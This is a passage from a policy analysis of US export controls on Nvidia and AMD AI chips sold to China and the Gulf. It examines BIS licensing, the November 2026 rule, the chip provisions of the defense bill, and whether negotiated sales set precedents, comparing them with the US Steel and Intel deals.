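The records that Congress released don't settle it either, because they end in May and the report describes "recent months". The early approvals don't look especially rushed. Nvidia dates its first H200 licenses to February 2026. If BIS was acting on applications filed around December 19, when Nvidia applied to supply Tencent, it took between 44 and 71 days.

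That is longer than BIS used to take on an average application. In fiscal year 2023 it handled 37,943 applications, or roughly 150 a working day, in an average of 38 days and denied about 2 percent of them. Most were for goods far less sensitive than an H200. The extra 100 applications a year that BIS expected from its January rule would add less than 0.3 percent to the annual total, though each probably takes far more work.

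Events in August 2025 give a better sign of how negotiated sales affect the agency. Reuters reported on August 1 that turmoil at BIS had left thousands of applications stuck, and cited an official who called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. Commerce defended Kessler's leadership. A week later, just after Huang met with Trump, BIS reportedly began issuing the H20 licenses. A machine tool exporter with no access to the White House presumably had to keep waiting. The order in which BIS handled these applications evidently depended on more than their filing dates, though the backlog had other causes and there seems to be no public count of the staff time the chip deals took.

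Politics may also have affected enforcement, though the evidence is thinner. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler after the company's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave that order. If the report is right, the official who was pressing for approvals also controlled how investigators could approach Nvidia, though a department can have good reasons to send all contact with a company through one office.

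The little-known outlet YAC News says Commerce had added no company to the Entity List, which BIS uses to require licenses for shipments to particular foreign companies it considers a risk, since October 2025. Its article *Lutnick reportedly resisted blacklisting Nvidia customer Megaspeed despite intelligence warnings* (2026) holds Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly responsible. Trump met Xi in October 2025, and keeping the peace with Beijing is a plausible motive for the pause in listings, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

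### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

When BIS released its remote access rule on November 15, 2026, it said in a press release that two other bodies had ordered the rule and drafted it: the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Agencies rarely credit their rules to others. The council does not issue regulations, and the Treasury is not among the three departments that ordinarily review export licenses.

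Commerce had seemed in charge of the rule shortly before. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The two accounts are compatible if Commerce officials were finishing a text that others had dictated, or if the Treasury and the council took over at the end.

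The rule came out during a public dispute within the cabinet. EconoTimes' *Bessent challenges Lutnick over delays in Mega Speed export curbs*, published the same day, relayed a Bloomberg Television report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over delays in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Five days later, International Business Times' *Bessent Says Nvidia H200 China Sales Policy Stays* (2026) reported that Bessent was frustrated with the enforcement of chip restrictions and said several federal agencies had supported tougher measures. He still said the H200 policy would stay. BIS may therefore have included its sentence about authorship to give Bessent credit, or to make clear whom to blame if the rule went wrong.

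BIS issued the rule under Commerce's authority, so it is legally BIS's rule no matter who drafted it. A company would struggle to challenge it on the ground that the wrong people wrote it, because ECRA exempts such rules from most of the law on administrative procedure. In practice, though, an operator in Johor that wants to know whether two of its buildings count as "linked data centers" will ask BIS, whose staff may not know what the drafters meant. It is also unclear whether BIS can change the text in response to companies' comments without going back to the Treasury.

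This episode complicates the usual complaint about political direction. Pressure from above reportedly favored the seller in the H200 approvals, but in November it led to the tightest new chip controls in over a year.

### The case for direction from the top

Elected leaders have a good claim to make these decisions. Congress gave the power over exports to the president in ECRA, and the licensing procedure ends with an appeal to the president. Deciding whether to slow China's AI industry at the cost of Nvidia's sales is a matter of national strategy, and voters can't remove a licensing officer who decides badly. A president should be able to relax the policy even if most experts at BIS and the Pentagon disagree.

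Leaders can also win concessions that licensing staff can't. A licensing officer can ask G42 to describe its locks and cameras, but has no authority to discuss the UAE's relations with China. The pressure on G42 to give up its Huawei equipment came from the US government as a whole. No one at BIS could have traded chip-design software for rare-earth magnets while processing an application.

These arguments support political control over policy better than they support instructions about individual licenses. When Trump decided to let Chinese companies have H200s, he changed the rule, and everyone could see and criticize the change. But if staff receive an unrecorded instruction to approve one order, the public can't tell whether it reflects the president's policy or a favor to the applicant. Staff who expect to be overruled may also stop writing down their doubts, which leaves officials with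 less information for the next decision.

Leaders' bargaining power also depends on a credible review. An American negotiator can tell an Emirati official that the Pentagon will never accept Huawei equipment next to the chips, but this argument only works if the Pentagon can hold up the sale.

### What ECRA keeps secret, and what Mast released

Outsiders can rarely check whether a review was serious, because the law keeps most of it secret. Section 4820 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to withhold license applications, license decisions and related information from the public, even under freedom of information requests, unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The rule is sensible in its purpose, because applications reveal a company's customers, quantities and prices, and companies might tell BIS less if their competitors could read them.

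The same confidentiality rule also hides matters of public policy in negotiated sales. Trump announced publicly that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, but the rule covered the number of chips BIS then approved and the buyers' names. The Secretary could have released the totals but did not.

Under ECRA, the executive branch can't use this secrecy to keep licensing information from Congress. Commerce must give the information to a committee with jurisdiction over export controls if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

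Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the H200 and AMD records on November 19, 2026. The committee calls this "the most detailed public disclosure" in the history of ECRA. Its announcement says that Mast exercised his own authorities and doesn't mention a committee vote. If there was none, Nvidia and AMD could object that the statute gives the decision to the committee and not its chair, but they would have little chance of getting a remedy from members of Congress. In October 2021, the committee voted before it released figures on licenses worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and $42 billion for SMIC's.

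The November 2026 disclosure gave the public its first substantial information about the H200 policy, but it came more than six months after the latest entries in the records. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. A committee that gets its information this late can embarrass officials over a sale but has little chance to influence it.

A committee chair also chooses what to release and when. Mast supports tighter controls, and he published the records while Congress was negotiating over those controls. A chair who favored the sales could have kept the same records private, although the senior Democrat on the committee would still have been entitled to read them.

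### The three acts in the defense bill

Congress had tried to write chip controls into law before. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia said the act would solve a problem that didn't exist. About a month later, BIS put a similar requirement into its January rule, so the administration accepted the requirement as a condition it could drop at any time, but not as a law.

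The chip measures gained momentum in late 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) attributes this to revelations about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Senator Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, approved the measures shortly before he questioned Huang on December 3. The immediate cause was therefore more a smuggling scandal than opposition to presidents negotiating sales, though the bill would restrict both.

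The House and Senate armed services committees released the negotiated text on December 8. It runs to more than 4,000 pages, and its provisions on chips come from three earlier bills:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** Commerce must refuse all licenses to export chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. Weaker controlled chips remain eligible, with a cap on volume and advance notice to Congress.
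- **Chip Security Act:** AI chips exported for use in data centers must have a security mechanism that helps to detect diversion. This could also affect buyers in friendly countries such as South Korea.
- **MATCH Act:** The bill keeps the 150-day deadline for new controls on chipmaking equipment and the extension of US controls to allies that don't follow.

These details come mostly from *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (부산일보). It also says that Commerce would have to license remote access to advanced chips by Chinese companies above a certain scale. BIS already restricts chips for data centers with such customers, but through an interim rule, and in 2025 it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement. A statute would be harder for a later administration to remove.

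The equipment controls cover ASML's DUV immersion machines and advanced tools for bonding chips together. They exempt existing factories in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, so Samsung and SK Hynix can probably keep equipping theirs. *美NDAA 반도체 3법…삼전닉스 中공장은 예외* (2026), from 이데일리, another South Korean newspaper, also reports this exemption. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the equipment provisions were softer than those in the original MATCH Act but would still stop China from buying several important tools it can buy now.

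The House could vote on the bill that week. The earlier votes are weak evidence of how much support the chip provisions had. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its first version on July 22 by 216 to 212, and that Democrats mostly opposed it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill, the SAVE America Act, and Trump had said he would sign nothing else until he got it. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions, none of which has that act's name.

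Putting chip controls into a defense bill also makes them harder to veto. A president can veto a resolution against a single arms sale without blocking other legislation, but vetoing the defense bill would also block the military's annual authorization. Trump did veto the annual defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

### One sale to China under the AI OVERWATCH Act

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The table compares the current procedure with the December 8 text as published summaries describe it.

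| Step | Now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Performance | BIS decides which chips it will consider, and can change its policy by rule | BIS must refuse any chip above the level in the law, and nobody can change that level for 18 months |
| 2. Volume | BIS rule caps sales to China and Macau at 50 percent of US sales | The law sets a 50 percent cap for each chip |
| 3. Review | Commerce and other departments | Apparently the same |
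| 4. Notice | None required | Commerce sends Congress the application and draft license at least 15 days before approval |
| 5. Decision | BIS can approve as soon as the review ends | BIS can approve once the notice period ends |

The H200 appears to fall below the performance limit, since Reuters and Bloomberg describe the ban as covering Blackwell-generation chips. The sale therefore passes the first step. Suppose Nvidia has supplied 100,000 H200s to American customers and 35,000 to China and Macau. The cap is 50,000, so Nvidia can supply only 15,000 more and has to reduce the order.

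The departments review the application, and on March 1 BIS is ready to approve it. It now has to send the application and the draft license to Congress and wait until at least March 16. Committee staff can see who the buyer is, whether its parent company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and how BIS expects to check on the chips. If a member complains that the screening of remote customers is too weak, BIS can tighten the license, defend it or ignore the complaint.

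It is less clear whether Congress could stop the sale. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Mast introduced it in December 2025, gave Congress 30 days to review a license and let it block the license by joint resolution, as with arms sales. Shepardson and Freifeld write that the December 2026 measures would "give Congress power over advanced chip exports", but 부산일보 describes only the 15-day notice. Even if a resolution remains possible, the president could veto it. The notice would matter mostly because officials would have to defend each license before they issued it.

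The bill would change much more for a better chip. If the Shanghai company asked for Blackwells, BIS would have to refuse at the first step, even if Trump had already promised them to Xi Jinping. If the bill became law in December 2026, the performance level could not change until June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term. Until then, the president could offer China such chips only with a new act of Congress.

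The bill seems to leave the Gulf deals largely unchanged. The published summaries link the ban and the notice to China and other countries of concern, which would not include Qatar or the UAE. In the UAE, G42 and the other named recipients can import advanced chips without a license, so BIS has no draft license to send. The security mechanism would still apply to chips in Abu Dhabi, but Congress would learn no more about what the UAE had promised in return for them.

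### What the industry objects to

Nvidia and ASML both argue that such restrictions help their Chinese competitors. The danger is more serious for equipment because controls on it could last many years.

Nvidia has also warned against adding hardware controls to its chips, arguing in August 2025 that backdoors and remote "kill switches" would help hackers. This objection is weaker if Commerce requires only a mechanism that reports a chip's location, which is much less dangerous than one that can turn the chip off. The risk to sales is easier to demonstrate, since Beijing has publicly expressed doubts about the H20, and buyers in other countries may not want American tracking in their data centers either.

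Chip companies could object to the 15-day notice because it adds delay and could lead to informal holds by members of Congress. The notice itself would add only about a sixth to a 90-day review. But if Commerce came to respect informal holds, as the State Department does for arms sales, a customer in Shanghai might wait months without knowing why.

Confidentiality is the better objection. Each notice would give Congress the names of Nvidia's customers and the quantities they wanted, and Mast has already shown that such information can end up on the internet. Chinese officials could use it to find out which companies were ordering American chips against their advice. Congress could reduce this risk by publishing only totals, such as the number of chips approved each quarter for each country. The public would then know how large the sales were without seeing individual companies' orders.

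## Does one negotiated sale shape the next?

A negotiated chip sale shapes later ones mainly by changing what companies and governments expect to give or get for a license. It has little force as a legal precedent. The US government has charged for chip sales to China twice, at a higher rate the second time. It does not appear to have charged exporters in other industries, although some officials and critics expected in August 2025 that it would.

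### What kind of precedent a license deal can set

In the strict sense, a precedent is a court ruling that binds later courts. A deal can lead to one only if someone sues over it. Other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but a federal appeals court's rulings bind the trial courts in its region, and the Supreme Court's rulings bind them all. No court appears to have ruled on either chip charge.

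Later applicants can also cite an agency's past practice as a precedent for the same treatment. This is difficult with chip licenses because BIS keeps its decisions confidential and ECRA limits suits over inconsistent treatment. The 15 percent deal was also hardly BIS's own practice. Export Compliance Daily reported that the deal surprised the agency's officials and that some of its lawyers learned of it from the news. Applicants can more easily cite the January 2026 rule, which is public, and the license records that Congress released in November. A company offered 40,000 H200s can now ask why Tencent got 75,000, though BIS may not have to justify the difference.

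A practice can gain some legal weight if presidents repeat it often enough and Congress accepts it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated such settlements. If license charges went unchallenged for decades, a future president might defend them with the same argument. Two charges in two years are far too few to support it. Members of Congress also objected from the start, and Congress has expressly banned license fees.

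One license deal most easily shapes the next by creating an expectation. Once Nvidia has agreed to pay, AMD can guess what officials will ask of it, and once the UAE has its chips, Qatar knows roughly what to request. Such effects are hard to prove because negotiators rarely explain what influenced them, so the best evidence is usually what they ask for next.

### Two views in August 2025

Bernstein analysts wondered at the time whether the 15 percent deal was a one-off or a slippery slope, according to IBTimes UK's *AMD and Nvidia to Divert 15% of China Chip Sales to US*.

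The analysts interviewed by Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, mostly thought the 15 percent payment was a one-off that came out of Trump's trade negotiations. Ray Wang of the Futurum Group, a research firm, noted that before the payment was agreed, the administration had signaled it would license the H20 as part of a trade truce. He saw the payment as an add-on that let the government raise some revenue. If he was right, it would not spread to sales unrelated to the truce. Fortune (2025) reported that Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute also doubted the arrangement would last, but because he considered it plainly a tax.

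Others thought the damage was already done. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that "political whim" now decided what companies could export, which was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, expected similar arrangements with other companies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that companies in other strategic industries might pay their way out of restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also saw the deal as a model but approved of it, calling it a "beta test" and asking, "why not expand it?"

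Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, was more hopeful and expected objections from Congress, the media and the bureaucracy to discourage any further weakening of the controls.

### How the predictions turned out

Four months after the H20 deal, Trump announced a 25 percent payment for the more powerful H200, and this higher rate counts against the view that the first deal was a one-off. Miller's pushback had begun by then but did not prevent this second relaxation. Part of Wang's explanation still holds, because the H200 decision also followed talks with China's president. Both charges came when Washington relaxed a control on China during wider negotiations, so they may be a feature of those negotiations rather than of export licensing in general.

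Scissors was right that the 15 percent arrangement would not last in its original form. The administration replaced it with an import duty. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* predicted that the duty would face less legal scrutiny. This change is probably the best evidence that the H20 deal influenced the H200 policy, since the administration seems to have kept the idea and looked for a safer legal basis.

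The charge has spread less among chipmakers than Trump suggested. He wrote in December 2025 that the same approach would apply to "AMD, Intel and others", according to investingLive. Engadget's *Trump administration imposes a 25 percent tariff on high-end chips* reports that the White House named AMD's MI325X when it announced the duty in January. But AMD had already agreed to the 15 percent share on an earlier chip, so the duty added a better AMD chip but no new company. There is no public sign that Intel has received a license on these terms. If it did, the government would license and tax the sales of a company in which it is the largest shareholder.

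The wider expansion that Bessent proposed has not happened either, as far as the public record shows. AIwire (2025) reported that the White House had signaled it might extend the revenue share, but no exporter outside the AI chip business appears to have paid one. Former officials also wondered whether a company could buy permission to supply a foreign firm on the Entity List, but no such deal is publicly known.

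The November 2026 rule tightened BIS's license requirements and did not offer a way to pay for an exemption, which counts against the view that the H20 deal had ruined the control system. The rule looks like the resistance Miller had predicted, although it came fifteen months later and a smuggling scandal seems to have influenced it more than the H20 deal did. The administration also kept the H200 policy, and it announced the Qatari chip deal four days after the rule took effect. Lind's criticism therefore applies better to decisions on particular sales than to the whole system.

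All these decisions came from one administration, so it is hard to tell whether earlier deals influenced later ones or all of them reflected the president's preferences. A president who likes to ask companies for concessions will probably do so more than once, whatever happened the first time. Trump had made a similar bargain in the steel industry before the H20 deal.

### US Steel and Intel

In June 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel in return for letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the company. A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. This one lets the president stop US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or, in many cases, moving production abroad. The Defense Production Act allows a president to block a foreign purchase that threatens national security and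 officials to negotiate terms to reduce the threat. President Biden had blocked this purchase in January 2025, so Nippon Steel knew that a refusal was possible.

The government struck its bargain with Intel two months later. Trump had called on the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and the two men met on August 11, the day Trump confirmed the H20 payment. Later that month the government took 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). In exchange it released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

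Court documents show how officials pressed for the shares. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for example in winning customers. According to its minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later.

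| Bargain | What the government could withhold | What it obtained | Legal basis | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | Approval of a foreign purchase | Veto rights | Defense Production Act | Nippon Steel accepted the terms to complete its purchase |
| H20, August 2025 | Export licenses | Promise of 15 percent of sales | None named | Nvidia bargained Trump down from 20 percent |
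| Intel, August 2025 | Grants already awarded | 9.9 percent of the company | CHIPS Act, as the administration reads it | The board agreed, and a shareholder alleges extortion |
| H200, January 2026 | Export licenses | 25 percent import duty | Section 232 | Not needed for a tariff |

In all four cases, a company needed something from the government and gave up money or control to get it. Intel has the best claim that officials coerced it, because they were withholding grants it had already won, whereas Nvidia gained permission for sales the government had barred. But Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

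The golden share has the firmest legal basis, since Congress expected officials to negotiate conditions on foreign purchases, though it is debatable whether the location of a headquarters affects national security. The Intel stake is more doubtful. Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, points out that Congress has authorized only a handful of agencies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, to take equity. She argues in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026) that earlier governments used the CHIPS Act and similar laws to offer grants and loans, and that using them to become a shareholder is potentially illegal. Critics of the H20 payment make much the same complaint, and they can also cite an explicit ban on fees.

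A court may rule on the Intel bargain first. A suit by the shareholder Richard Paisner has been in federal court in Delaware since April 10, 2026, and Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists it as a request to review an agency's decision. The next hearing is on December 10. A ruling on whether Commerce could demand the shares might help other companies that gave in under pressure, but a dismissal because Paisner is the wrong plaintiff would help them very little.

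Government ownership has spread much further than license charges. Washington held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen. Schatz (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies* that the stakes were worth nearly $30 billion in September. Some Democrats, including former Biden officials, are considering how to use such stakes for climate and labor policy, and Mueller (2026) writes in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that they are looking ahead to 2028. This is the clearest sign of an expectation that could outlast Trump, but so far these Democrats are only discussing the idea, and it concerns ownership rather than export licenses.

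### How companies have responded

A company that can negotiate a price may put less effort into complying with the rules. Nvidia used to respond to tighter controls by designing weaker chips, such as the H800 and the H20. For the H200, it lobbied for months and ended up with a charge on a chip it had not weakened. There is good evidence that Nvidia lobbied for access, but less that it set out to pay for it. By Trump's account, he asked for the money in the H20 deal. Huang's public argument was about the market itself. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country".

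Exporters of H200s must still meet BIS's security conditions as well as pay the charge. Nvidia also still sells less powerful products that comply with export rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. At list prices, these would cost over $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's best quarter of licensed H200-generation sales in China. The orders may not all be delivered, but they give Nvidia a strong reason to keep designing chips that need no special deal.

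In November 2026 Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls, national security policy and trade risk, according to Technopolis News. It is too early to say whether the committee will change how the company deals with Washington. No chipmaker is publicly known to have offered the government a payment before officials asked for one.

### Waiting for a better offer

China discouraged purchases of the H20 in August 2025, and by December Trump was offering the H200, a more powerful chip. A government could reasonably conclude that refusing the first offer leads to a better one, whatever the reason for refusing.

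Beijing then set its own terms for the H200. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running the models. According to AsiaOne, officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licenses had to stay outside the mainland. In 2025 Wang had doubted that government guidelines would stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. He was right that the companies wanted the chips, but he underestimated Beijing's willingness to enforce its policy.

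Still, Beijing's reported motive is to avoid dependence on American technology, and nothing public shows that it asked for a newer chip or a lower duty in return for letting in H200s. Waiting is also expensive. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times as much as a year earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Another offer is therefore possible, although the defense bill before Congress would rule out the best chips.

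In the Gulf, the later deal looks somewhat better for the buyer, since Qatar's national AI company can receive a larger share of the chips than G42 was to get under the draft for the UAE. Qatar may have used that draft as a starting point, or it may have wanted fewer chips in total. There is no public evidence that Qatar or Saudi Arabia delayed a purchase to get better terms.

### Doubts among allies

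When the H20 agreement became public, critics warned that the deal would make it harder to convince allies to restrict their own sales, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*. The Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi said it signaled to allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers when Nvidia can supply some of the same companies for a 25 percent charge. An American official could answer that a lithography machine lets China make chips for years, whereas an H200 is only one chip. But that answer would persuade the Dutch government only if it trusted Washington not to allow sales of the machines for a charge too.

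This is still a prediction. No allied government appears to have cited the chip payments as a reason to refuse an American request. The Dutch government has objected strongly to American pressure over ASML, but that dispute began well before the payments, and the government's public complaint is that another country wants to decide Dutch export policy. The Netherlands has also kept its own controls in place.

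### What predictable terms would have to include

A supporter of negotiated sales could reply that most of the harm comes from secrecy and improvisation, and that the government could avoid both by publishing terms that apply to everyone. The Pentagon's surcharges on arms sales show that even a percentage charge can be routine. Taylor-Kale similarly thinks equity stakes could be useful if Congress defined when the government may take them and guarded against conflicts of interest and political patronage.

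The terms for chips would first have to state what is not for sale, because companies will keep lobbying if they believe that any refusal is negotiable. The government would also have to name the law that allows each demand and publish the rate of any charge, the value it applies to, its due date, and whether the company gets a refund if the buyer's government rejects the shipment.

Investment would need a formula too. Suppose the terms required $5,000 of new investment in American data centers for every chip. A Kenyan company that wanted 10,000 chips would know it had to invest $50 million, and a Saudi company that wanted 100,000 would have to invest $500 million. Officials would need a test for what counts as new, or a sovereign wealth fund could relabel money it already planned to spend.

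Comparable buyers should face the same inspections and limits on remote use. The government would also have to say how long the terms last and what happens to existing orders when they change. It should publish its reasons for any exception and disclose any financial ties between the buyer and officials or their families. Regularly published totals of chips approved and money received would let outsiders check whether the government was following its own terms.

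Under such a system, buyers could split or trim their orders to stay under a threshold, and officials would find it harder to make an unusual but valuable demand, such as the removal of a particular Huawei system. A published price for a license would also violate the fee ban more openly than a private understanding does, so Congress would have to change the law first.

Publishing terms does not make them last either. BIS published detailed quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule and abandoned them four months later. The November 2026 rule is also public, but Morrison Foerster says it makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data center projects were legal, which could unsettle companies that thought they had followed the rules. Terms written into a statute would be more stable, though they would bind only the American side. Nvidia knew the H200 conditions and the duty rate from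 January 2026 but could not know how many chips Beijing would let in.
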